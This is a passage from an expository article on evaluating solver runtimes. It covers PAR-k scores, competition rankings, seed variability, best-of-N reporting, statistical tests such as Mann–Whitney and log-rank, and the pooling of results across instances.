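The fourth rule is the most open to dispute, because people often break such rules when they choose between gambles. Graham and colleagues argue that runtimes are different, since a user can limit the loss by stopping the run.

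### PAR-k as a utility function

Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, show that PAR-k fits this framework. Ranking solvers by PAR-k is the same as ranking them by the average of

u(t) = 1 − t/(k · c) if t < c, and 0 otherwise.

The average of u is 1 − PAR-k/(k · c), so the algorithm with the lowest PAR-k always has the highest average utility. This average never falls when the cutoff rises. For B and k = 2, it rises from 0.55 at a cutoff of 60 seconds to 0.76 at 100 seconds. Amadini and colleagues therefore recommend rescaling PAR to a fixed range when experiments have different cutoffs.

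Under this formula, an answer that arrives just before the cutoff is worth 1 − 1/k times as much as an immediate one, which is nothing for k = 1, half for k = 2 and 90% for k = 10. As k grows without limit, the score approaches the share of instances solved.

The factor k can also be expressed as a price. Suppose a user pays for every second of computing, earns a fixed sum for an answer and gives up at the cutoff c. PAR-k is the right score for this user if an answer is worth (k − 1) · c seconds of computing. PAR-2 with a cutoff of 5,000 seconds is therefore right if an answer is worth 5,000 seconds of computing, and PAR-10 with a cutoff of 3,600 seconds is right if it is worth nine hours. In the example with a cutoff of 100 seconds, B is the better choice if an answer is worth more than 48 seconds of computing. It is easier for a user to judge whether an answer is worth that than to decide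 whether k should be 1 or 2.

### Unknown deadlines

Many users don't know their deadline in advance. If every answer before the deadline has the same value, the utility of an answer at time t is the probability that the deadline comes later than t. A deadline that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and c gives 1 − t/c, the utility function of PAR-1. For a user who knows only the average deadline m, Graham and colleagues recommend e^(−t/m). This is the probability under an exponential distribution, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond the known average.

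Such scores depend less on unfinished runs than the mean does. With an average deadline of 60 seconds, B's ten runs have an average utility of 0.48. A's average is 0.65 if its three unfinished runs would never have finished, and 0.71 if they would have finished just after the cutoff. A is therefore ahead on these runs, whatever would have happened after 100 seconds. With an average deadline of 300 seconds, B scores 0.86 and A scores between 0.69 and 0.90, so the cutoff was too short to show which is better.

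Graham and colleagues prove more generally that the computing time needed to estimate an algorithm's average utility has an upper limit that does not depend on its mean runtime, even if that mean is infinite. For example, if the average deadline is 60 seconds, 666 runs, each stopped after 180 seconds if unfinished, are enough to estimate the average utility to within 0.1 with 95% probability.

The choice of utility function can matter a great deal. Graham and colleagues took 972 parameter settings of minisat, measured on 20,118 instances, and found the best setting for each of four utility functions. When they scored each best setting by the other three functions, it reached between 63% and 99.8% of the best available utility, depending on the pair of functions. In the parallel track of the 2021 SAT Competition, every utility function they tried gave a different top three.

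### The 2023 SAT Competition under other scores

Graham and colleagues (2025) also test how much the SAT Competition's results depend on k = 2 and a cutoff of 5,000 seconds. They use runtimes from the 2023 main track to plot a curve for each solver showing the share of instances it had solved by any given time.

The winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, dominates only two solvers, which came 8th and 16th, so these two can't outrank it under any utility function. It nearly dominates some others. For example, its curve is above that of the 21st-ranked solver at all times beyond about 10 seconds, and fewer than 10% of all solutions took less than that. A user who doesn't care about differences below 10 seconds can treat this as dominance too.

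For the rest, the ranking depends on the score. With k = 2, the winner is best for cutoffs above about 1,000 seconds. Below that, the fourth-ranked solver is best, apart from a narrow range around 1,000 seconds, where the third-ranked solver leads and all three are very close. With a cutoff of 5,000 seconds, the winner is best for every k.

The lower ranks show the same pattern. With the cutoff at 5,000 seconds, replacing PAR-2 with a plain count of solved instances moves the 42 solvers by less than one place on average. Lowering the cutoff to 1,000 seconds moves them by four places, and lowering it to 10 seconds moves them by twelve. In this competition, the choice of time limit affected the rankings more than the choice between PAR-2 and a count of solved instances.

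This is useful for someone choosing a solver without knowing the time limit. The fourth-ranked solver is not far behind the best one at any cutoff, while the winner can be well behind at short cutoffs. However, the analysis rescores runs from a contest with a cutoff of 5,000 seconds, which the developers knew when they submitted their solvers. They might have tuned them differently for a cutoff of 500 seconds.

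Heule and colleagues report that engineers and scientists at Amazon Web Services found the time limits of the parallel and cloud tracks too long for most applications there. They suggested 1,000 seconds for the parallel track and 200 for the cloud track, and said that the results would stay mostly the same. The 2026 competition used these limits, according to KIT (2026), the university whose solver won the parallel track.

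### Fixing the score in advance

Although k = 2 is arbitrary, PAR-2 has practical advantages for a competition. The organisers serve many users with different needs, so they have no single utility function. PAR-2 needs only the runtimes and the cutoff, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Because a solver's score does not depend on the other entrants, a researcher can later run a new solver on the same instances and similar hardware and see roughly where it would have ranked. PAR-2 also separates solvers that solve the same number of instances, and *The QBF Gallery 2023* (2026), a comparison of solvers for a harder problem related to SAT, finds it especially useful for this.

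The strongest argument for PAR-2 is that the organisers announce it before they run any solvers. The SAT Competition (2026) defined the score in its call for solvers, and the Pseudo-Boolean Competition published its new rule two months before the submission deadline. Without such a rule, organisers can choose among many rankings. The organisers of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition once counted about 200 possible rankings of their results, even without varying the scoring scheme, and joked that every solver could be first in one of them.

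A researcher comparing two solvers can do the same by writing down k and the cutoff before the first run. The chosen values won't suit every reader, so the report should also show how the result changes with other values. Changing k requires no new runs. Neither does lowering the cutoff, provided the solvers do not plan their search around the time limit, because the researcher can reclassify the longer runs as unfinished. Raising the cutoff requires new runs. *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores* handles this well, taking its main results from the 3,600-second cutoff that came with the data and reporting a check at 1,800 seconds separately. For two solvers, the most useful extra figure is the k at which the order changes. A statement such as "B is better for k above 1.48 at a cutoff of 100 seconds" lets readers apply their own value of k, which a PAR-2 score alone does not.

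In October 2025, organisers and other representatives of 15 solver competitions met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to discuss how to evaluate solvers. Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, in *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, report that the participants saw no universal method that guarantees a fair and robust comparison, and thought good practice depends on a competition's goals, its solvers and the norms of its community. They wanted organisers to explain their decisions openly and to balance a short list of winners with detailed reporting, including rankings that reflect different needs. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition did some of this in 2026 by keeping its old count of solved instances as a secondary ranking. A user who needs as many answers as possible within the hour can use that ranking, which places the hybrid solver second among the sequential solvers,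 with 354 solutions.

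## Seeds, repeated runs and best-of-N reports

Any score, including PAR-2, comes from a limited number of runs, and the length of each run depends on its seed. Two careful reports on the same solvers, with the same instance, cutoff and scoring method, can therefore disagree by chance. A report can also mislead by giving one solver more tries than the other, or by choosing the seeds after seeing the results.

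### How much the seed matters

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture and Compilation Co-Design for High-Rate Quantum Product Codes*, measured how the seed affected solver runtime while building a compiler for quantum computers made of single atoms. The compiler plans how the atoms move using an SMT solver, a program that extends SAT solving to formulas about numbers and other data. They ran the solver with five seeds on each of ten instances. The slowest seed took 4.2 times as long as the fastest on average, and 11.4 times as long on the most extreme instance. The largest gap was 1.9 hours. No seed was consistently fast across the instances.

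These ratios are smaller than exponentially distributed runtimes would usually give. In about half of all sets of five exponential runs, the slowest run takes more than 14 times as long as the fastest. If the SMT solver's runtimes were exponential, the chance that all ten instances had ratios of 11.4 or less would be below one in 5,000. The solver therefore varies less between seeds than well-tuned local search does. Even so, a fourfold difference due to the seed alone is larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

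Trivial changes to the input can have the same effect as a new seed. In *Statistical Methodology for Comparison of SAT Solvers*, Nikolić compared four variants of the solver MiniSat on 50 shuffled versions of each of 292 industrial formulas and 300 graph-colouring formulas. Shuffling reorders the clauses and the conditions inside them and renames the variables, which leaves the problem logically the same. A normal experiment uses one version of each formula. In three of the twelve comparisons, picking that version at random would have reversed the ranking of the two solvers with a probability between 6% and 26%, even though each set had roughly 300 formulas.

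Developers of mixed-integer solvers, which look for the best solution when some variables must be whole numbers, call this *performance variability*. Reordering a problem's rows and columns, or moving to another machine, leaves the mathematics unchanged but can change which of several equally good options the solver tries first, and therefore the rest of the search. So a deterministic solver's time on one instance is also a kind of random draw, even though repeating the run gives the same time.

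The size of the effect depends on the instance. Barnoff and Bright (2025), in *North-East Lattice Paths Avoiding k Collinear Points via Satisfiability*, used SAT solvers to search for long staircase paths on a grid with no k points of the path on one line. They observe that runtimes vary most on satisfiable formulas and less on unsatisfiable ones, where no run can finish early by happening to find a solution. They ran each benchmark with 15 seeds and reported the median.

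### The best of N runs

Giving one solver more runs than another biases a comparison of their shortest runtimes, because the shortest of N runs tends to get shorter as N grows. It doesn't bias a comparison of means, although a mean from 50 runs is more precise than a mean from 5.

If F(t) is the probability that a run finishes within time t, the shortest of N independent runs takes longer than t with probability (1 − F(t))ᴺ, as does the first finish among N parallel copies. For an exponential runtime with mean μ, this probability is e^(−Nt/μ), so the shortest run is also exponentially distributed, with mean μ/N. An algorithm with a mean of 100 seconds therefore has an expected best time of 20 seconds over 5 runs and 2 seconds over 50. If a paper reports the best of 50 runs for its own solver and the best of 5 for a rival with the same exponential runtime distribution, the expected reported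 times will differ by a factor of ten.

This advantage does not depend on the runtimes being exponentially distributed. If two identical solvers are given 50 runs and 5 runs, the fastest of the 55 runs is equally likely to be any one of them, so the solver with 50 runs has the better best time in 50 cases out of 55, or 91%. Counting an instance as solved if any of N runs solved it has the same flaw. A solver that succeeds in 30% of its runs has a 97% chance of solving the instance at least once in ten runs.

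Using equal numbers of runs removes the bias, but the best time is still a very noisy statistic. When runtimes are exponentially distributed, so is the best of N runs, and its standard deviation therefore equals its mean, whatever N is. If two researchers each measure the best of ten runs for the same solver, one figure will be at least twice the other in two cases out of three. The average of the same ten runs has a standard error of only 32% of the mean.

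### The argument over peak performance

*A critical note on experimental research methodology in EC* (Eiben and Jelasity, 2002) nevertheless defends the use of best results in evolutionary computation, a family of optimisers that improve a population of candidate solutions by random variation and selection. Researchers usually rank these optimisers by average solution quality. Eiben and Jelasity argued that a user often wants the best solution from several runs or several days of computing, which they called peak performance. In that case, they argued, the average matters little.

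Birattari and Dorigo (2007), in *How to assess and report the performance of a stochastic algorithm*, set out to refute the main argument for reporting best results and recommended the mean instead. Ivković, Jakobović and Golub (2016), in *Measuring performance of optimization algorithms in evolutionary computation*, summarise the objection as being that another researcher can't reproduce a best result, so it can't measure an algorithm's performance. But in a passage quoted in *Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms* (2022), Birattari and Dorigo conceded that it is "perfectly legitimate" to run an algorithm N times and use the best result, and that a sound methodology should take this practice into account.

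Both sides therefore accept the practice but disagree about how to measure it. "Run the algorithm N times and keep the best" is itself an algorithm, and one best-of-N result is a single run of it. An experimenter can measure it properly by repeating the whole batch many times and averaging the results. Ivković and colleagues suggest reporting quantiles of the single runs instead, which takes less computation. Given the probability that one run reaches a certain quality, or finishes within a certain time, the formula for parallel copies gives the probability that at least one of n runs does. In their example, an algorithm has a 75% chance of reaching the required quality within 1,000 seconds, so four parallel copies have a 99.6% chance. Readers can insert their own n, which they can't do with a published best result.

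Ivković and colleagues make one exception. The report should include the best solution found if it is better than any previously known for that instance, but as information about the instance, not the algorithm. For example, Barnoff and Bright found a path of 327 steps with no seven points on a line, when the previous record was 260. Anyone can check the path, and it is equally valid whether it took one try or a thousand.

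Reporting the best of N runs is harder to justify for runtimes than for solution quality. An optimiser may find a better solution on a later run, so a user has a reason to run it several times. A Las Vegas algorithm's first answer is already correct, so the user has no reason to run it again on the same input. Best-of-N runtimes therefore matter only to users who run N copies in parallel and take the first answer.

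### Charging for all N runs

Users who run N copies in parallel and stop when the first one finishes wait only for the best time, but they use N times that much processor time. If the runtime is exponentially distributed with mean μ, the expected best time is μ/N, so the expected processor time is N · μ/N = μ, the same as for a single run.

Other runtimes behave differently, as solvers A and B show. If each solver's ten measured runs were its true runtime distribution, ten racing copies of A would take 2.4 seconds on average and use 24 seconds of processor time, about half the 47.3 seconds used by a single copy restarted every 100 seconds. Ten racing copies of B would shorten the average wait from 47.5 seconds to 22.5, but they would use 225 seconds of processor time, almost five times as much as a single run.

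Liu and colleagues race ten seeds in the stage of their compiler that looks for the shortest plan, and they try two plan lengths at a time, so the race can occupy 20 processes. They write that racing could be an order of magnitude faster than running a single seed. In their five-seed data, a gain that large occurs only on the most extreme instances, and only if the single run happens to use the slowest seed. The mean of five runs is always shorter than the slowest one, so the average gain from racing five seeds must be below 4.2. The gain would have to be 5 for a race on five processors to use no more processor time than a single run. Racing therefore shortens the wait but uses more processor time, which is a sensible trade for someone waiting for a compiler.

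A best-of-N runtime is legitimate if the report counts the time used by all N runs. The report should state N, give both the waiting time and the total processor time, average over many sets of N runs, and use the same number of processors for the competing solver.

### Seeds chosen after the results

Suppose an experimenter reruns solver A with a new seed whenever a run reaches the cutoff, and reports the first ten runs that finish. The expected mean of these ten runs is 4.4 seconds, the same as when A's unfinished runs are dropped, but the table now shows ten finished runs out of ten, so readers can't tell that any runs were left out.

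Some researchers treat the seed as a setting to tune and keep the fastest one. The resulting time is repeatable, since the same seed gives the same run on the same instance, but it is still a best-of-N time. The seed's advantage may also not carry over to other instances. Liu and colleagues found that a seed that was fast on one instance had no lasting advantage on the rest.

Adding runs until a difference appears is harder to spot, because the report includes every run. An experimenter might run each solver ten times, test for a difference, and add ten more runs if the result is not yet significant. A single test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference between two identical solvers 5% of the time. Testing up to five times as runs are added raises that chance to about 14%.

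The remedy is to choose all the seeds before the first run, for example 1 to 50, and to publish the runtime or failure for each.

### The same seed number for two solvers

Many experimenters run both solvers with seeds 1 to 10 and mistakenly assume that this makes the comparison fair, or even that it pairs the runs, as if two drugs had been tested on the same ten patients. The two solvers use the same random numbers differently. Solver A might use the first number to pick a variable while solver B uses it to choose a starting assignment, after which the searches have nothing in common. Seed 7 can be lucky for A and unlucky for B, so comparing one run of each with seed 7 is no better than comparing a run of A with seed 7 to a run of B with seed 12.

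Treating the runs as pairs also wastes information. Each of A's finished runs was faster than every run of B, so A wins seven of the ten pairs under any pairing. The sign test, which counts only wins and losses, gives a p-value of 0.34. A test that compares every run of A with every run of B gives 0.14.

Sharing seeds does help in two cases. If the seed generates the instance, as for random formulas, both solvers need the same seeds because they need the same formulas. And if the two programs are versions of one algorithm that make the same random choices in the same order, a shared seed gives both the same start. The variance of the difference between two runtimes X and Y is

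Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 · Cov(X, Y),

so pairing is useful when the covariance is positive. An experimenter can check this by correlating the paired runtimes. For two versions of a search that diverge at their first different decision, the correlation may be close to zero.

### Comparing all pairs of runs

The Mann–Whitney test ranks the runs of both solvers together, from fastest to slowest. A's seven finished runs take places 1 to 7, B's ten runs take places 8 to 17, and A's three unfinished runs share the last three places. If each of A's runs is paired with each of B's, A is faster in 70 of the 100 pairs. If both solvers had the same runtime distribution, every ordering of the 20 runs would be equally likely, and A would be faster in 50 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of about 13. Counts of 70 or more, or 30 or fewer, would occur about 14% of the time, so the p-value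 is about 0.14.

The test assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions, and it can handle unfinished runs if all runs have the same cutoff. A's three unfinished runs count as slower than all of B's runs, whether they would have needed 101 seconds or a year to finish. If both solvers have unfinished runs, a comparison between an unfinished run from each counts as a tie.

The share of pairs that A wins is an estimate of the *Vargha–Delaney effect size*,

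P(T_A < T_B) + ½ · P(T_A = T_B),

where T_A and T_B are the runtimes of one run of each solver. It is 0.70 here. A value of 0.5 means that neither solver tends to be faster, and 1 means that A always wins. By convention, researchers call values from about 0.56 small, 0.64 medium and 0.71 large. Those labels come from studies of human subjects, and they fit runtimes poorly. If two exponential runtimes differ by 20% on average, the faster solver wins only 54.5% of the pairs, which doesn't even count as small, although a company with a large computing bill would gladly take the saving.

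The p-value of 0.14 means only that ten runs each are too few to establish which solver tends to win, not that A and B are equally fast. Their runtime distributions are clearly different. After 8 seconds, 70% of A's runs have finished and none of B's. Under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a gap at least that large would have a probability of about 1% if the two distributions were the same.

The opposite mistake is to take a low p-value as a sign of a large difference. In a second experiment, Nikolić ran the four MiniSat variants on 15 shuffled versions of each formula and combined the results over all formulas in a set. The p-value was below 0.001 in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but Nikolić considers some of these differences negligible. In one such comparison, on industrial formulas, the faster solver's advantage corresponds to winning at most about 53% of the pairs of runs.

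The effect size also doesn't measure how much time a win saves, and it can rank solvers in a cycle. Suppose solver X takes 2, 4 or 9 seconds, Y takes 1, 6 or 8, and Z takes 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. Then X beats Z, Z beats Y, and Y beats X, each in five pairs out of nine, though all three have a mean of 5 seconds. A report should therefore give the effect size alongside a mean, a median or a curve.

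### When the curves cross

The log-rank test, the standard way to compare survival curves in medicine, also handles unfinished runs. Each time a run finishes, the test compares A's actual share of that finish, 1 or 0, with the share expected if every run still going were equally likely to finish. When the first run finishes at 2 seconds, ten runs each of A and B are still going, so A's expected share is 0.5. At 20 seconds, three runs of A and ten of B are still going, so A's expected share is 3/13.

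These shares add up to 6.9 expected finishes for A. The observed number is 7, and the p-value is about 0.96, so this test gives almost no evidence that A and B differ.

The result arises because the curves cross. A finished seven runs in the first 8 seconds, against an expected 2.9, and none after that, against an expected 4.0, so the early surplus and the later deficit almost cancel. The log-rank test works best when one solver's chance of finishing in the next second is always the same multiple of the other's, as it is for two exponential runtimes. It can completely miss a large difference if the advantage switches from one solver to the other.

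The Gehan test, which Nikolić uses, weights each finish by the number of runs still going, so early differences count for more. When all runs have the same cutoff, the test is equivalent to comparing all pairs, which gives A's share of 0.70.

A test at a fixed deadline avoids the problem of crossing curves. It compares the shares of runs finished by then, usually with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if both solvers were equally likely to finish. At a deadline of 10 seconds, A has finished seven of ten runs and B none, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. At 100 seconds, A has finished seven and B all ten, which gives a p-value of about 0.21. Both tests are correct, and each is relevant to a user with that deadline. An experimenter who tries several deadlines and reports the best one is again choosing after the fact.

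### Intervals by resampling

Unlike a p-value, an interval gives a range for the size of a difference. The resampling that gave A's ERT a range of roughly 15 to 105 seconds is called the *bootstrap*. It works for almost any statistic, and experimenters usually report the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated values.

The interval for the Vargha–Delaney effect size is 0.4 to 1.0, which includes 0.5, so the data don't show which solver tends to be faster. The interval for B's median is 30 to about 62 seconds. A's median is estimated at 5.5 seconds, but its interval starts at 3 seconds and has no upper end, because in about 15% of the samples at least five of the ten runs are unfinished and the median is unknown.

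*Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms* proposes keeping the time fixed and expressing the uncertainty as an interval on the probability instead. With 101 runs, the standard error of a probability near 50% is 5 percentage points, so between about 40% and 60% of all runs will finish within the measured median time. With ten runs, the range is about 19% to 81%. This method is convenient for runtimes because the interval is finite even when the median might lie beyond the cutoff.

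The bootstrap only resamples the measured runs. If a solver hangs once in 1,000 runs and none of the measured runs hung, no resample will include a hang, and the interval's upper limit will be too low.

### How many runs

For exponential runtimes, the number of runs needed follows from a short calculation. The mean of n runs has a relative standard error of 1/√n, so its logarithm has a standard error of about 1/√n, and the difference between the logarithms of two such means has a standard error of √(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that. If the slower solver's mean is r times the faster one's, this requires

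ln r = (1.96 + 0.84) · √(2/n), so n ≈ 15.7 / (ln r)².

The rank test needs about a third more runs in most cases, because it uses only the order of the runtimes:

| Ratio of the means | Share of pairs the faster solver wins | Runs per solver, comparing means | Runs per solver, rank test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33 | 47 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 96 | 131 |
| 1.2 | 0.545 | 470 | 630 |
| 1.1 | 0.52 | 1,700 | 2,300 |

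Detecting a difference half as large on the logarithmic scale takes four times as many runs. With ten runs per solver, only differences of about 3.5 times or more are likely to be detected. Very small samples can't give a significant result. With three runs each, the rank test's p-value is at least 0.10, even if every run of one solver beats every run of the other.

For runtimes that aren't exponentially distributed, the formula has to be multiplied by the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. This ratio is 1 for an exponential distribution and about 0.5 for B, so detecting a 20% change to B would take about 115 runs instead of 470. If some runs reach the cutoff, n counts only the finished runs, so a cutoff that stops half of them doubles the number of runs needed. If the tail is heavy, no number of runs is enough to compare the means, and the experimenter has to compare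 ranks or the runtimes with restarts.

The formula also helps in reading other people's results. For exponential runtimes, the median's relative standard error is about 44% larger than the mean's, so with 15 seeds per configuration, as in Barnoff and Bright's paper, a comparison of medians would have an 80% chance of detecting a factor of about 4.4. On four satisfiable benchmarks, a more compact encoding of the constraints cut the median time by factors of 4 to 31, in most cases far too much for chance to explain. Adding clauses about points that no valid path can reach cut it by factors of only 1.04 to 1.29. If the runtimes are anywhere near exponential, 15 seeds can't confirm a gain that small on any one of these benchmarks, though all four medians improved. On one unsatisfiable benchmark, the same clauses reduced the time from 2,843 seconds to 26, and there the number of seeds hardly matters.

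### Practice and advice

Arcuri and Briand reviewed software-engineering papers from 2009 and 2010 that used randomised algorithms, often to generate test cases. They conclude in *A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms* that these papers tended not to account properly for the algorithms' randomness. They recommend comparing runtimes with the Mann–Whitney test and the Vargha–Delaney effect size, and reporting every p-value, significant or not. Their rule of thumb is to run each algorithm 1,000 times on each instance, or explain why that was impossible.

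With 1,000 runs per solver, a comparison of exponential runtimes can detect a difference of about 13%. For A and B, those runs would take about 22 hours on one processor. On an instance that takes an hour per run, they would take six weeks per solver, and few experimenters will run a solver that long on a single instance. Nikolić found that the measured differences between the MiniSat variants stabilised after about 10 to 15 shuffled versions of each formula, and suggests using somewhat fewer formulas to make time for the extra runs. This works because Nikolić averages over a set of formulas, so no single formula needs a conclusive result. Ten to fifteen runs would be too few for a claim about one instance, unless the difference is several-fold.

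## Averaging over many problem instances

Most comparisons of solvers use many instances, often several hundred, because users want to know how a solver will perform on new problems. The experimenter then pools all the runs or averages them into one figure per solver. The pooled runtime curve is the average of the curves for the individual instances, and it can have a shape that none of them has.

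### A curve that no instance has

Suppose a solver's runtime is exponential on every instance in a test set, with a mean of 1 second on half of the instances and 1,000 seconds on the other half. The chance that a run on a randomly chosen instance finishes within t seconds is

F(t) = ½ · (1 − e^(−t)) + ½ · (1 − e^(−t/1000)).

This curve reaches 49.9% after 5 seconds and then rises very slowly, to 52.4% after 50 seconds and 54.8% after 100. As with solver A, restarting after about 5 seconds seems to help, and the restart formula E[min(T, c)]/F(c) supports this. With c = 5, it gives an expected runtime of 2.99/0.499, or about 6 seconds, compared with a mean of 500.5 seconds without restarts.

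Restarts would in fact save nothing. A restart changes the seed but not the instance, and the runtime on each instance is exponential, so the solver still needs 1 second on average for an easy instance and 1,000 for a hard one. The formula is valid only if the runtime distribution is the same after a failed try as before it. Here it differs, because 99.3% of the runs still going after 5 seconds are on hard instances.

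A single instance can produce the same curve. On Hoos's formula with the trap, about half of the runs were quick and half were very slow, and restarting did help there. Ten runs on each instance would distinguish the two cases, because quick and slow runs would occur on the same instance only if the variation came from the algorithm's random choices rather than from differences between instances.

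Pooling runs from many instances can also create a heavy tail. Suppose the runtime on each instance is exponential, and the rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 per second. The share of all runs that last longer than t seconds is then (1 − e^(−t))/t. For large t this is close to 1/t, so the pooled distribution has a heavy tail with α = 1 and an infinite mean, although no single instance has a heavy tail. The same kind of pooling can produce power laws when language models make repeated attempts at many problems.

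Hoos and Stützle generated random 3-SAT formulas with 100 variables and 430 clauses, kept 100 that had a solution, and ran WalkSAT 1,000 times on each. The median number of steps varied greatly between formulas, especially among the hardest tenth. For a single formula of this kind, the run-length distribution is close to exponential, so restarting after a cutoff does not help. Averaging the 100 distributions nevertheless produces a false best cutoff at about 750 steps.

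On a formula with a median of about 39,000 steps, like the one in the earlier WalkSAT example, a try of 750 steps succeeds about 1.3% of the time. The solver would need about 76 tries on average, which would save no time and would probably lose some, because each new try starts from a random assignment and has to reach the neighbourhood of a solution again.

### When the average is the right curve

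The usual reply is that users do not meet one instance over and over. They meet a stream of different ones, and for them the pooled curve is the runtime distribution. Chiarandini and colleagues define performance on a class of instances in this way, as

p(x) = Σ p(x | π) · p(π), over all instances π in the class,

where p(x | π) is the probability of result x on instance π and p(π) is the probability of meeting that instance. A company that receives a new formula from each customer and has to answer within 5 seconds will succeed 49.9% of the time in the example above, exactly as the pooled curve predicts.

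This is a good reply to any question the user asks before the run starts. It doesn't justify restarting, because a user who is deciding whether to stop a run has already learned something about the instance. The pooled cutoff is useful only to someone who can change the instance as well as the seed. If any problem in a long queue will do, giving up after 5 seconds and moving to the next one yields an answer about every 6 seconds. Hoos and Stützle accept this reading of their 750 steps, but point out that it favours easy instances over hard ones. They think most people who test on random formulas want a realistic picture that includes the hard ones.

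The result also depends on p(π), since the test set has to resemble the problems that the user will meet. If 90% of a user's problems are easy, the chance of an answer within 5 seconds is 89%, and a test set that is half easy and half hard gives the wrong prediction. Test sets are rarely random samples. Beiranvand, Hare and Lucet (2017), in *Best Practices for Comparing Optimization Algorithms*, mention a widely used collection in which about half of the problems have solutions at whole-number coordinates, so an algorithm that rounds its guesses may look better than it is. They suggest shifting each problem by a random amount and checking that the results stay the same.

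### Means, counts and cactus plots

Suppose solvers A and B also run once on each of five further instances, with these runtimes in seconds:

| Instance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 | 90 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 40 |

The common summaries disagree about which solver is better:

| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, in seconds | 20.3 | 11.8 |
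| Geometric mean, in seconds | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Shifted geometric mean, shift of 1 second | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Shifted geometric mean, shift of 10 seconds | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Instances solved within 3 seconds | 3 | 2 |
| Instances solved within 50 seconds | 4 | 5 |
| Instances on which the solver is faster | 4 | 1 |

As before, the arithmetic mean suits a user who cares about total time, which is 101.3 seconds for A and 59 for B. But instance 5 accounts for 90 of A's 101.3 seconds, and without it A would have had the lower mean. On a larger test set, a few very hard instances can decide the result in the same way. The arithmetic mean also needs a runtime for every unfinished run, so reports often substitute a penalty score such as PAR-2.

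The geometric mean of n runtimes is the nth root of their product. It depends on ratios, so being ten times as fast counts equally at 0.1 seconds and at 1,000 seconds. According to *Probabilistic Performance Profiles for the Experimental Evaluation of Stochastic Algorithms* (Barreto, Bernardino and Barbosa, 2010), Fleming and Wallace showed that this is the right mean for results divided by a reference solver's results. On the five instances, the arithmetic mean of the ratio of A's runtime to B's is 0.71, which suggests that B takes about 1.4 times as long as A. The arithmetic mean of the ratio of B's runtime to A's is 5.1, which suggests that B takes about five times as long. The geometric means are 0.34 and 2.9, which are reciprocals, so the choice of reference solver makes no difference.

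Few users care whether a problem takes 0.1 seconds or 1, however, and the geometric mean gives that difference as much weight as one between 10 minutes and 100. The *shifted geometric mean* reduces its weight by adding a constant s to every runtime and subtracting it again at the end:

[(t₁ + s) · (t₂ + s) · … · (tₙ + s)]^(1/n) − s.

With s = 0 this is the geometric mean, and as s grows it approaches the arithmetic mean. Benchmarks of mixed-integer solvers often use a shift of 1 or 10 seconds. In the example, A wins with a shift of 1 second and B wins narrowly with 10, so an experimenter has to fix the shift in advance, as with the k of a penalty score. The shifted mean also has no simple interpretation as the time a user spends. It is best for tracking the typical speed-up between versions of one solver over problems of very different sizes.

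Counting solved instances requires no runtimes for unfinished runs, but the counts depend on the cutoff. A has solved more instances at 3 seconds, B has solved more at 50, and both have solved all five at 100. A *cactus plot* shows the count for every cutoff. It sorts a solver's finished runs from shortest to longest and plots the kth runtime against k, which gives the pooled runtime curve with its axes swapped. Beiranvand and colleagues describe a similar plot for optimisers, called a *data profile*. It shows the share of problems that an optimiser solves within a given budget of function evaluations, where the budget grows with the number of variables.

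A solver's curve in either plot depends only on its own runs, but the plots don't show which instances it solved. Two solvers with identical curves might have solved the same 100 instances, or 100 each with none in common. In the second case, running both in parallel would solve all 200. A scatter plot with one point per instance and one solver's runtime on each axis shows the difference.

### Performance profiles

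Dolan and Moré (2001), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, wanted a summary that a few hard problems could not dominate. They also objected to dropping every problem on which some solver failed, which is unfair to the most reliable solver, and to penalty scores, because the size of the penalty is subjective. Their method divides each solver's runtime on an instance by the shortest runtime that any solver achieved there. The *performance profile* of solver s is the share of instances on which this ratio is at most τ:

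ρₛ(τ) = (number of instances on which s takes at most τ times the best time) / (number of instances).

At τ = 1, the profile gives the share of instances on which the solver was fastest. For very large τ, it gives the share the solver solved, because a failed run has an infinite ratio. In the five-instance example, A's profile starts at 0.8 and reaches 1 at τ = 2.25, while B's starts at 0.2 and reaches 1 at τ = 10. A is ahead at every τ below 10, even though B's total runtime is little more than half of A's.

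Dolan and Moré tested four optimisers on 17 applications, with four instances of each. On the whole set, LOQO had the highest profile at every τ. It was fastest on about 58% of the instances and solved about 87% of them. On the 11 optimal control and parameter estimation applications, LOQO was still fastest most often, on 61% of the instances. But MINOS was the best choice for solving 75% of the instances as efficiently as possible, and SNOPT solved the most, over 90%. MINOS and SNOPT are designed for problems with few degrees of freedom, which are more common in the smaller set. LOQO was therefore the clear winner on one mix of instances, while on the other the best of the three optimisers depended on the user's goal.

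A performance profile is less reliable for ranking the solvers that are not the best. Gould and Scott ran three solvers on 207 least-squares problems in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (2016). The fastest solver was ma97 on 59% of the problems and diag on 34%, and the profile of the third solver, mi35, lay below both others for every τ up to 5. When Gould and Scott removed ma97 and redrew the profiles, mi35 was ahead of diag for every τ up to 10.

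They explain the reversal with a small invented example, in which the solvers, here called P, Q and R, have the following runtimes:

| Problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

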